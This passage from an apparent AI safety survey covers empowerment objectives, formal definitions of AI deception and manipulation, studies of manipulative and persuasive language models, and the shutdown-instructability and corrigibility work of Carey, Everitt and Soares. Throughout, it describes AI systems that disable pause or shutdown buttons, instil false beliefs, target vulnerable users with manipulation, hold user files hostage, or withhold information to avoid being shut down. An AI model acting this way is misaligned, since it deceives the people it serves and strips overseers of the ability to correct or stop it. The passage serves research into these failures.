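| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

An assistant that tries to work out the user's goal can do worse than one that ignores goals, especially if it can freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise that interferes with the user's goal. In some layouts, the assistant blocks the bystander by standing on the bystander's goal. In others, the bystander starts out trapped in a corner and the assistant leaves them there. Leaving them there counts as disempowerment only because a random assistant would sometimes move the box, so the choice of baseline matters here as much as it does for impact penalties.

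Yang and colleagues also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned less reward as a result. An assistant can also hardly do this for bystanders it knows nothing about.

A simple sum also allows a large gain for one person to make up for the loss of everything by another. Heitzig and Potham prevent this by combining the powers $I_h$ of all humans h into

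$$-\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h},$$

with ξ at least 1. If two people have 1 bit each, taking away one person's last bit then cannot be worthwhile, however much the other gains. Their only experiment so far is a gridworld in which a locked door blocks one human's way. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside, without knowing where the human wanted to go.

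Most of Heitzig and Potham's other predictions come from analysing simple models. In one model in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), a person gives the wrong command 10 per cent of the time. The robot would ask for confirmation once before obeying, which raises the person's capability of getting what they want from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking twice would take longer and bring it slightly below 0.96. The robot would also usually let people pause it. But it would usually disable a button that destroys it, because people would then lose its help permanently, and it might disable the pause button too if it considered its help valuable enough. It might even give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if the truth would leave them less able to attain their goals. Heitzig and Potham are not sure that these effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they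 increase human power as the robot measures it. But they are serious faults in a system that is supposed to follow instructions and leave people's judgement alone.

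## Influence on people's beliefs and preferences

Heitzig and Potham's robot might tell people something false in order to increase their power. To say exactly when an agent has done this, we need to represent a person's beliefs in a causal model. We also need to distinguish misleading someone from informing them, since useful answers also change beliefs.

### Belief and deception

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use definitions that Ward, Everitt and two others proposed in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*. These refer only to behaviour. Let D be an agent's decision, $D_{\varphi}$ the decision it would make if it observed that a proposition φ was true, and $D_{\neg\varphi}$ the decision it would make if it observed that φ was false. The agent believes φ if

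$$D = D_{\varphi} \neq D_{\neg\varphi}.$$

For example, a man who takes an umbrella believes it will rain if he would have left the umbrella at home had he learned that the day would be dry. If he carries it every day regardless, we can't infer what he expects from his behaviour, and under the definition he has no belief about rain.

The definition does not allow for degrees of belief. A cautious man who takes an umbrella because there is a 30 per cent chance of rain acts just as he would if he knew rain was coming, so under the definition he believes it will rain.

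An agent S deceives another agent T about φ if three conditions hold:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a war game. A signaller is strong nine times out of ten and knows whether it is. The target sees only whether the signaller defends or retreats, then decides whether to attack. The target gets 1 point for attacking a weak signaller or sparing a strong one. The signaller gets 2 points if the target spares it, plus 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

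In equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only signallers that retreat. A weak signaller earns 2 by bluffing but would earn only 1 by retreating honestly, because the target would attack. All three conditions hold when the signaller is weak. It intends the target's decision in the sense defined earlier for influence as a means, because if the target were certain not to attack, the signaller would earn 3 by retreating and would no longer bluff. The target falsely believes that the signaller is strong, because it acts as it would if it had seen a strong signaller, and it would have attacked if it had seen a weak one.

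The third condition requires only that S does not believe φ. The signaller can see that it is weak, but it defends either way, so by the behavioural test it has no belief about its own strength. If the condition required S to believe that φ is false, the bluff would not count as deception.

Sahbane and colleagues' second game illustrates what each condition excludes. A number X is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. A sender sees X and reports a number, and a receiver then bets on the value of X. The sender usually gains from a correct bet, but one time in ten it would gain more if the receiver bet on the next number up, with 0 following 2. Since most reports are honest, the receiver does best to trust them all. The first row of the table describes deception in this game, and the other rows describe variations on it. In every row, the receiver hears "0" and bets on 0.

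| Situation | Sender intends the bet | Receiver's belief is false | Sender does not believe X = 0 | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X is 2, and the sender profits from a wrong bet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| X is 2, and the sender earns money only for saying "0", whatever the bet | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| X is 0, but the sender misreads it as 2 and tries to mislead | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| X is 2, but the sender misreads it as 0 and reports honestly | Yes | Yes | No | No |

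In the second row, the false belief is a side effect. The third row is an attempted lie that happens to be true, and an overseer would presumably want to know about it even though it deceived nobody. The last row is an honest mistake.

Sahbane and colleagues trained a signaller in each game while keeping the other player's policy fixed. With no safeguard, the signaller learned the deceptive policy in both games. They then tried two remedies, a path-specific objective and a shield. The path-specific objective trains the agent as though its signal could not affect the other player. The shield starts from a policy known to be honest and replaces it with a better one only after checking every possible situation for deception.

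Both remedies produced the best honest policy in the war game. In the betting game, the sender can earn something only by influencing the receiver, so the agent with the path-specific objective learned nothing. The shielded agent learned to report X. Each game has only one step and so few situations that a program can check them all. Sahbane and colleagues expect that checking every situation might become intractable in larger settings, where a designer might have to check a random sample instead.

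### Manipulation without a false belief

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, consider a wider range of influence. They describe four features that a definition of manipulation might use (incentive, intent, covertness and harm), but do not settle on one definition.

A system has an incentive to manipulate people if manipulation increases its reward in training, and Carroll and colleagues suggest using the instrumental control incentive to detect this. Incentive alone is a poor test of manipulation, because a system's behaviour can differ from its incentives, as it did for the chatbot. For instance, a language model may manipulate people only because it imitates manipulative text from the internet. Intent distinguishes a systematic pattern from an accident, such as a random action that a system tries once during training. But there is no agreed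 way to measure intent, especially in systems whose model of the world we cannot easily inspect.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues argue that when people are aware of the influence, the system is persuading them if they agree to it and coercing them if they do not. Asking people whether they noticed the influence is unreliable, because they may misunderstand how the system works and the question may suggest an answer.

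Assessing harm requires comparing a person's situation with what would have happened otherwise, which raises the same problem of choosing a baseline as impact penalties do. Manipulation is also not always clearly harmful. Changing the default on organ donor forms greatly increases registrations by relying on people's inertia, and some people would call that beneficial manipulation. Others have proposed counting all intentional influence as manipulation, harmful or not, but that would include a program that chooses maths exercises to help pupils learn.

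Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation and point out that one can also manipulate people by telling the truth. Suppose I don't want you to board a plane, so I tell you about real, recent plane crashes. If you falsely conclude that your own flight will crash, I have deceived you. But if the stories frighten you so much that you would stay at home even if you knew the plane would land safely, your decision no longer depends on whether the flight is safe. By the behavioural definition, you then have no belief about its safety, so I have not deceived you. All four features of manipulation can still be present, since I wanted you to stay, told the stories for that reason, hid my purpose and spoiled your trip.

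The two accounts may also differ on the war game. The target knows that the signaller defends whether it is strong or weak, and does not attack because most signallers are strong. A weak signaller therefore deceives the target about its strength, but does not hide how it is trying to influence the target. Carroll and colleagues do not specify what the target must be unaware of for influence to be covert, so it is unclear whether this case qualifies.

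A designer who tests only for false beliefs could therefore approve a system that frightens its users with true stories. But the broader account is harder to turn into a test, because each of its four features requires a separate judgement.

### When the person changes

We can check a belief against the facts, but there may be no similar standard for a preference. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) represents a person by a cognitive state θ, which includes everything that affects how the person evaluates what happens. Each θ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and an AI system's actions can change θ.

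In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob would at first rate this at −100, but it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further exposure at +100. If the system stops, he reverts to his original state. Suppose we train the system to maximize the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step. Over two steps, converting him gives −100 + 100 = 0, no better than leaving him alone. Over three steps, it gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system converts him.

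Bob's original reward function favours never showing him conspiracy theories, and his later one favours always showing them. Carroll and colleagues call such a problem normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have. The mathematics does not determine which of Bob's reward functions the system should follow. They point out that influence with the same structure can seem desirable, for example if the system encourages Bob to do exercises that he hates at first but comes to enjoy. A causal model can therefore show that an agent changes somebody's preferences, and why, but not whether the change is bad.

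To define influence, Carroll and colleagues compare a policy π with a policy $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ of doing nothing. The policy π influences the person over H steps if

$$P(\theta_0, \ldots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \neq P(\theta_0, \ldots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

An objective creates an incentive for influence if this holds for every optimal policy. This definition is close to that of an impact incentive with inaction as the baseline, but it compares distributions and has no threshold. It therefore includes side effects.

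They compare eight objectives and find a fault in each.

| Objective | Preferences used to judge each step | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at that moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | Those the person ends up with | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial | Those the person starts with | Can stop people from changing their minds |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on these |
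| Constrained real-time | The person's at that moment, but they must develop as they would have without the system | Often leaves nothing to do |
| Myopic | The person's now, looking only one step ahead | Still allows influence that pays off at once |
| Privileged | One set chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguous desirability | All possible ones, each of which must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

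A system that aims to satisfy a person's initial preferences gains nothing from changing them, because it ignores any later changes. This makes the objective seem safe, but satisfying those preferences may still change them. Suppose Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would dislike the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial preferences would encourage him to write, and would keep encouraging him after he came to hate it.

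Shortening the period over which a system plans doesn't reliably help either. A system that plans only one step ahead would not convert Bob, but it might show users clickbait, which gets clicks now and loses their trust later. A system that plans further ahead would avoid the clickbait but convert Bob. Carroll and colleagues analyze the real-time objective in a simple class of problems where an irreversible action changes the person's reward function. They prove that if the average reward attainable after the change is higher than the best attainable without it, a long enough planning period always creates an incentive to make the change.

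In 2022, Carroll and colleagues tested penalising recommenders for shifts in users' preferences. They were trying to reduce such influence without choosing a single correct set of preferences. They estimated the shifts using a model of users trained on records of past interactions. Because the users were simulated, the results can be compared with those of a recommender trained on the users' true behaviour. The table shows engagement scores for the same recommendations under three sets of preferences.

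| Preferences used to judge | True user model, no penalty | True user model, penalty | Estimated user model, no penalty | Estimated user model, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 | 6.40 | 5.48 |
| The user's initial ones | −0.08 | 6.21 | −1.24 | 5.61 |
| Those the user would have had with a random recommender | −1.09 | 4.57 | −1.83 | 4.43 |

Without the penalty, the recommender scored well only when judged by the preferences it had helped to create. The penalty reduced its engagement in the top row by between 14 and 30 per cent. The large gains in the other two rows are less surprising, because the penalty is built from those standards. The estimated user model worked almost as well as the true one, which is more encouraging because a real company would have only an estimate. But real users might be much harder to predict than simulated ones.

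### Language models that learn to manipulate

Language models can learn to manipulate the people who provide their reward. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) gave an early demonstration. Models trained by reinforcement learning on ratings from simulated users, such as a thumbs up, reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

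Such targeting is hard to detect. If 2 per cent of users are vulnerable and an auditor tests a model with 50 users chosen at random, there is a 36 per cent chance (0.98⁵⁰) that none of the 50 is vulnerable. The targeting is also hard to see in an average. If the model completely changed the opinions of 2 per cent of users and left the others alone, its average effect on the scale used for performative power would be only 0.02.

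Later studies used real people. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from them. It builds on work by Shen and colleagues, who found that agents with hidden incentives could measurably change users' beliefs in the short term during everyday advice conversations.

The largest such evaluation by an AI developer is probably Google DeepMind's study of its model Gemini 3 Pro. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two investment funds, or chose between two food supplements. They then either talked to the model or read cards, both of which argued for one side, and answered again.

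The model had a hidden goal in both of its conditions. In one, its instructions told it to use specific manipulative tactics. In the other, they told it not to invent information or deceive the participant. The table covers participants who started on the opposite side to the one being argued for, and shows how many of them switched. (The percentages come from the study's counts and odds ratios.)

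| Topic | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The model changed more minds than the cards did on policy and finance, and telling it to manipulate made no significant difference. It did significantly better than the cards on health only when told to manipulate. Effects on behaviour were smaller. Participants who had talked to the model were more likely to stake a small bonus on their choice in the finance task, but the model had no significant effect on donations in the policy task or on paying for supplements in the health task.

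Akbulut and colleagues also used a language model to look for eight manipulative cues in the policy conversations, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3 per cent of responses from a model told to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent of responses from a model not told to do so. Influence did not increase with the number of cues. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with smaller changes of mind, and disparaging other groups with larger ones. The counts are uncertain because the model that looked for cues agreed with human judges on only 57 per cent of a set of difficult cases.

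How much manipulation the experiment found depends on the definition. If manipulation means steering people towards a hidden objective, every conversation in both conditions attempted it. If it means using tactics that bypass people's reasoning, the model without manipulative instructions attempted it in about one response in eleven. Yet on policy and finance this model changed almost as many minds as the model with those instructions, so an evaluation that only counted tactics would miss most of its influence.

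### How persuasive models are

Arguments can also shift opinions substantially. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with human persuaders in four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation of about 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or a machine. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political.

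The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win prizes of up to £1,000. Some returned after two further sessions with a coaching tool, which showed them how the AI would have replied at any point in their earlier conversations. The table shows the change in agreement relative to the control group.

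| Human persuaders | Change (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised donations by 21.3 pence on average, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

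The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They averaged 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also reduced checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. However, this is a correlation, and the limit changed length, speed and content together, so neither result proves that the claims themselves persuade people.

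If claims persuade people, they need not be true to do so. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, and people whose partner made more inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that the partner had lied. People also felt that they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones, so it is difficult to tell informing from manipulating by looking at a person's reaction.

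The definition of deception covers only some of this influence. Supporting a policy proposal cannot be a false belief, because a proposal is neither true nor false. Individual claims made for or against the proposal can be false, and a model might repeat one whether or not the evidence supports it. By the behavioural test, the model would not believe that claim, and it could deceive a user who did. But a model that argued for its assigned side using only true claims would not be deceptive, however one-sided its selection.

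The effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. They detected no effect on a new donation. A single conversation may therefore do little lasting damage, but many people talk to chatbots every day, and nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect. A temporary change may also matter if the person has to make a decision while it lasts, such as whether to shut the system down.

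All these models were instructed to persuade, so the experiments measure how well a model can persuade, not how often an ordinary assistant would try.

### The legal definition

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain uses of AI that involve purposefully manipulative techniques with the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. A distortion can count even if nobody aimed for it, so the prohibition covers some influence that the causal definition of intent would exclude.

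The word "purposefully" may reintroduce intent. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written before the Act was final, proposed interpreting the word by reference to the system's own planning. On this reading, a technique is purposeful if it belongs to a systematic pattern of behaviour that serves some objective, rather than occurring merely by chance. The recommender whose users dislike political posts until their opinions change would plausibly qualify. A recommender that polarises users only because they already enjoy such posts would be harder to call purposeful, even though its effect might be as large.

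The prohibition also applies only if the practice causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers cannot ethically cause such harm in an experiment. Their participants risked small bonuses on invented funds and supplements. The results can therefore show that a model changes people's decisions, but a court would still have to decide whether similar influence outside the laboratory was likely to cause significant harm.

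## Conditions for a safe shutdown instruction

An AI system that can change people's minds can also influence whether they decide to switch it off. Carey and Everitt identify when a person can rely on a shutdown request to protect them from such a system. Their answer applies to a class of causal models called shutdown problems, which includes the chatbot example.

### The shutdown problem

In a shutdown problem, one agent makes two decisions, D₁ and D₂, and the model contains the path

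$$D_1 \dashrightarrow H \dashrightarrow D_2 \dashrightarrow S \dashrightarrow U,$$

where a dashed arrow stands for a chain of one or more arrows. H is the human's request, S shows whether the agent has shut down, and U is the human's utility. As before, H = 0 is a request to shut down and S = 0 means that the agent has done so. For the chatbot, D₁ is the choice whether to manipulate the user (M) and D₂ is the choice whether to keep running (K).

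S also covers any other agents that the agent has created, such as copies of the chatbot, so the agent may be unable to shut down, no matter what it chooses for D₂. The model can also include an arrow from H to S, to represent a human who shuts the agent down without waiting for it to comply. In an earlier model, the off-switch game of Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), the human chooses more or less rationally, whereas in a shutdown problem the human may react to the agent in any way.

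Real systems receive many instructions over time, not just instructions to shut down. Carey and Everitt suggest treating each moment of a long interaction as its own shutdown problem, in which D₂ is the current decision and D₁ is everything the agent did before. They expect shutdown to be the key case because a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further corrections.

They call a policy π beneficial if $\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] \geq 0$. Zero can represent whatever level of utility we want to require, since adding a constant to the utility does not change preferences. In the chatbot example, zero is the user's utility if the bot stops.

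### Obedience, vigilance and caution

An agent is obedient if

$$P_\pi(S = 0 \mid \text{do}(H = 0)) = 1.$$

Because the formula contains an intervention, obedience covers requests that the user would never have made, such as the one sent when the cat walked over the stop key. Obedience is needed to rule out a bot that does not interfere with its users but does the opposite of what they ask. Its users make the right request every time, but their expected utility is −1/2.

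Obedience doesn't help a user who makes the wrong request. Let $pa^H$ be the information that the human has when making the request. The human is vigilant if

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U \mid pa^H] < \mathbb{E}_\pi[U_{S=0} \mid pa^H] \implies H = 0.$$

The left side of the inequality is what the human can expect if the agent follows its policy, and the right side is what they can expect if something stops the agent. So a vigilant human asks for shutdown whenever stopping the agent would be better. Let C = 0 if the human is vigilant and C = 1 if not. The agent ensures vigilance if $P_\pi(C = 0) = 1$.

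Both expected values depend on the agent's true policy, including what it will do later, not on what the human believes about that policy. If the agent convinces the human that a harmful plan is harmless, and the human lets the agent continue when their information in fact pointed to harm, the human is not vigilant, however reasonable the decision seemed to them.

Vigilant people may ask for shutdown even when it would be better to let the system run, and they may have to if they have little information. Suppose that talking to an obedient bot is worth 1 to half of its users and −3 to the rest. Users who can't tell which group they are in would lose 1 on average by letting it run, so they have to ask it to stop every time, and they get 0. If users can tell, only those in the second group need to ask, and users get 1/2 on average.

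An agent can meet both conditions and still hold its user hostage. Suppose the chatbot starts by encrypting the user's files and keeps the only key in its own memory. If it stops, the user loses the files, for a utility of −5. If it runs, it charges for access to them, for a utility of −2. The user is right to let it run, and the bot would stop if asked, but the user is worse off than if they had never opened the app. To rule this out, Carey and Everitt require agents to be cautious:

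$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U_{S=0}] \geq 0.$$

The hostage-taking bot is not cautious, because shutting it down gives −5. But caution depends on the average over all possible outcomes, so it doesn't protect each user separately. If the bot treated only one user in ten this way, and gave each of the others something worth 1 that they kept after shutdown, the average would be 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the bot would count as cautious.

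A policy is shutdown instructable if it is obedient, ensures vigilance and is cautious.

### Why the conditions are enough

Carey and Everitt prove that every shutdown instructable policy is beneficial. The argument can be put as a contradiction. Take any information $pa^H$ that the human might have, and suppose that following the agent's policy were worse than stopping it:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U \mid pa^H] < \mathbb{E}_\pi[U_{S=0} \mid pa^H].$$

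1. Since the human is vigilant, they ask for shutdown, so H = 0.
2. Since the agent is obedient, it shuts down, so S = 0. (Obedience is about requests set by intervention, but setting H to a value it already has changes nothing.)
3. Setting S to 0 when it is already 0 changes nothing either. The two expected utilities are therefore equal, which contradicts the inequality.

So whatever the human knows, the agent's policy does at least as well as stopping. If we average over everything the human might know and then apply caution, we get

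$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] \geq \mathbb{E}_\pi[U_{S=0}] \geq 0.$$

(The published proof sums over the situations where stopping would be better and those where it would not. Step 3 shows that there are none of the former.)

The second step uses only requests that the human actually makes, so the guarantee needs only a weaker form of obedience, in which the agent always stops when it receives such a request. Carey and Everitt call a policy weakly shutdown instructable if it is obedient in this weaker sense, ensures vigilance and is cautious. One example is an honest bot that sees the user's values directly and acts on them. Its users ask it to stop exactly when it would have stopped anyway, so it never disobeys them. It isn't fully obedient, though, because it would ignore the cat.

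A policy can also be beneficial without meeting the conditions. Suppose an honest, obedient bot has users who know their own values but press the wrong key 20 per cent of the time. Their expected utility is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. But in one conversation out of ten, a user who should have asked the bot to stop tells it to go on, so the policy does not ensure vigilance. The bot does not cause these mistakes. Carey and Everitt stress that instructability is a joint property of the agent and the human, so an agent may have it with one person but not another.

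### The chatbot's policies

The table applies the conditions to the original chatbot, whose users know their own values and press the right key unless the bot manipulates them.

| Policy | Obedient | Ensures vigilance | Cautious | Human's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect-obey | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1/2 |
| Manipulate-obey | Yes | No | Yes | −1/2 |
| Respect-invert | No | Yes | Yes | −1/2 |
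| Manipulate-invert | No | Yes | Yes | 1/2 |
| Always stops | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |

All five are cautious, because U = S(2L − 1) is 0 whenever the bot stops. Under manipulate-obey, vigilance fails for the users whom the conversation harms (L = 0). They ask the bot to continue and it does, so U = −1. Under respect-invert, the same users ask the bot to stop and it ignores them, so the users are vigilant but the bot is disobedient.

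Manipulate-invert ensures vigilance even though the bot has led users to request the opposite of what would benefit them. Users whom the conversation would harm ask the bot to continue, but it stops, so not asking for shutdown does them no harm. Users who would benefit ask for shutdown, which is unnecessary but consistent with vigilance. The same confused users would not be vigilant with a bot that obeyed them. Manipulate-invert therefore leaves people as well off as respect-obey and fails only the obedience condition.

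Instructability protects people from harm but doesn't ensure that the system is useful to them. For example, a bot meets all the conditions if it always stops, or if it frightens every user into asking it to stop and then obeys. A designer therefore has to combine instructability with another objective.

### Stopping without a request

Shutdown instructability requires somebody to watch the agent all the time, which is often impractical. Carey and Everitt therefore define an alternative for agents that know when to stop by themselves. A policy is shutdown aligned if, for any information $pa^H$ the human might have,

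$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U \mid pa^H] < \mathbb{E}_\pi[U_{S=0} \mid pa^H] \implies P_\pi(S = 0 \mid pa^H) = 1.$$

Shutdown alignment leaves out the request and requires only that the agent stop when it should. By the reasoning in step 3 above, this is equivalent to requiring that the agent's policy never do worse than stopping, given what the human knows. A shutdown aligned policy that is also cautious is therefore beneficial, by the last part of the same proof.

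Every shutdown instructable policy is shutdown aligned, but the converse is false. Manipulate-invert is a counterexample. It is shutdown aligned because the bot infers the user's values from the reversed request and stops for exactly the users it would harm, but it is not shutdown instructable.

Carey and Everitt also ask when an agent can be shutdown aligned only by letting the human make an accurate request and then following it. They consider a cautious agent that controls its own shutdown and does not always stop. Their main assumption is that if there is any chance that the human will ask for shutdown or fail to be vigilant, then whatever the agent observes, it cannot rule out that its policy is doing worse than stopping would. They prove that if such an agent is shutdown aligned, it is weakly shutdown instructable.

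This theorem is weaker than it looks. An agent that can never rule out harm but sometimes keeps running will sometimes keep running when it should have stopped, so it is not shutdown aligned. The assumptions can therefore hold for a shutdown aligned agent only if the human is always vigilant and never asks for shutdown. In that case the agent is weakly obedient because it never receives a request it could disobey. The theorem doesn't show that an agent unsure of people's values must follow their requests, and in manipulate-invert such an agent does not follow them.

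### If the human changed their mind

Manipulate-invert serves its users well, but Carey and Everitt argue that it is still flawed. Their argument draws on a suggestion Alexander Turner made in 2020. To find out whether someone is really in control, we can ask what would happen if they wanted something else.

To define this, we keep the agent's policy fixed and replace the human's utility function with a new one, $g^U$. People with different goals may also make different requests, so we replace the function for H with a new one, $g^H$. A policy is non-obstructive with respect to a list of such changes if, after each of them,

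$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] \geq \mathbb{E}_\pi[U_{S=0}].$$

In other words, the human would never have done better by having the agent stopped. (The 2023 paper prints a strict inequality here, but Carey later has this one. With the strict version, a bot that always stops would count as obstructive.)

Even an obedient agent can fail this test after some changes, because the human might stop paying attention and let it keep running when it does harm. Carey and Everitt therefore consider only vigilance-preserving changes, after which the human is still vigilant in every case where they were vigilant before. They prove that a policy is non-obstructive for all vigilance-preserving changes if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance.

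One direction follows from the earlier proof. If a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance, then after any vigilance-preserving change the human is still vigilant by assumption. The agent is also still obedient, because obedience concerns what it does when an intervention sets the request, regardless of the function that normally produces the request. The new utility function doesn't affect obedience, because utility comes after shutdown in the model. The three steps then show that the policy does at least as well as stopping.

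For the other direction, we have to find a change that exposes any agent that fails on vigilance or obedience. If vigilance sometimes lapses, we can make the lapses more harmful. Take the honest bot whose users press the wrong key 20 per cent of the time, and suppose the users it harms now lose α instead of 1. The average utility becomes 0.4 − 0.1α, which is below zero once α exceeds 4. The users are as vigilant as before, but they would then be better off if the bot always stopped.

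If the agent is sometimes disobedient, let p be the probability that it keeps running when an intervention sets the request to "stop". Consider a person who asks for shutdown every time and loses 1 whenever the agent keeps running. This person is always vigilant. Their expected utility is −p, and stopping the agent would give them 0. (This is simpler than the published proof, which changes the request only in one situation where the agent would disobey.)

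For manipulate-invert, p = 1, so the person loses 1 every time. The bot also fails if its users make the same requests as before but come to care only about whether it stops when they ask, losing 1 each time it doesn't. Half of them ask it to stop and it ignores them all, so the average utility is −1/2, compared with 0 for stopping. Respect-obey gives 0 in both cases. Manipulate-invert works only as long as a request to stop is a sign that the user wants to go on, and people have no way to tell the bot that this has changed.

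Non-obstruction does not require caution. The bot that encrypts its user's files is non-obstructive because, once it has the files, the user is better off letting it run. Protecting against this kind of agent requires the full definition of shutdown instructability.

### Corrigibility

The definition formalises the older and broader idea of corrigibility. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it. They argue that most systems with goals would have a reason not to, because changing a system's goal or turning the system off makes its current goal less likely to be achieved. A system with the wrong goal would still have this reason after learning that its programmers intended something else. They list four criteria, which the table compares with the conditions for shutdown.

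| Soares and colleagues' criterion | Counterpart in a shutdown problem |
|---|---|
| Tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter the system or turn it off | Obedience, but only for turning it off |
| Do not attempt to manipulate or deceive the programmers | Ensured vigilance and caution, in part |
| Tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons, or at least report that they are broken | Obedience, since a request has to lead to S = 0 |
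| Preserve the programmers' ability to correct the system when it modifies itself or creates new agents | S = 0 only if agents it has created have stopped too |

The match is loosest for manipulation. Carey and Everitt point out that a shutdown instructable agent may still influence people's moods, their preferences, or their instructions about anything other than shutdown, if it does enough good to outweigh the harm. For example, it could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. It could even manipulate people into being vigilant.

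They claim that an agent which is cautious and ensures vigilance cannot avoid shutdown by making threats, deceiving people or withholding information. For withholding information, at least, this holds only on average. Suppose that a conversation is worth 1 to half of the users and −1/2 to the rest, and that users don't know which group they are in unless the bot tells them. If it tells them, the users it would harm ask it to stop, and the average utility is 1/2. If it doesn't, every user can expect to gain 1/4 by continuing, so vigilance does not require anyone to ask for shutdown. A bot that withholds this information can therefore be obedient and cautious and ensure vigilance, while avoiding every shutdown request that it would have received if it had told users their group. In his thesis, Carey leaves open how to motivate a system to give its overseer all the information they need to stay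 vigilant.

Soares and colleagues also set out five requirements for the utility function of an agent with a shutdown button. It should

- give the agent a reason to shut down when somebody presses the button;
- give it no reason to prevent this from happening;
- give it no reason to press the button itself or get somebody else to press it;
- give it a reason to create new agents only if they also obey shutdown commands;
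- otherwise have it pursue its normal task.

Carey and Everitt's conditions include no equivalent of the third or fifth condition. The bot that frightens every user into asking for shutdown violates the third condition, and the bot that always stops violates the fifth.

### Behaviour or motive?

Soares and colleagues' requirements concern what an agent has reason to do, while Carey and Everitt's conditions concern what it does and what follows. An agent that tries to manipulate people and fails may therefore be shutdown instructable, but Soares and colleagues would not accept it as safe. They argue that programming a system to search for something that would harm us is a mistake, even if we expect the search to fail. They liken penalizing such a system for deception to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. In their view, a smarter system might find a way around any such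 restraint, so designers should aim for a system that has no reason to resist.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) also defines corrigibility by incentives. A goal is corrigible if it gives an AI system no incentive to avoid shutdown or proper updates to the goal. But the absence of that incentive may not be enough. With the human's utility as its goal, the chatbot does equally well under respect-obey and manipulate-invert, so it has no incentive either to obey or to disobey. Respect-obey satisfies Carey and Everitt's definition, but manipulate-invert does not.

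The claimed advantage of a behavioural definition is that it is easier to test, although it is unclear whether anyone can test that something happens with probability one. The two approaches seem to serve different purposes. A behavioural condition can rule out an existing system whatever its motives are, while an absence of bad incentives gives some reason to expect that a system will keep behaving well in untested situations.

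### The need for the human's true utility

The most obvious difficulty with the conditions is that vigilance and caution both refer to U, the human's true utility. If designers knew U, they could build an agent that maximises it and would have much less use for shutdown requests. Corrigibility was supposed to help when designers are wrong about U. Nayebi (2026) describes corrigibility as a more "universally neutral" target than a specification of everything people value, but conditions that mention U are not neutral in this way.

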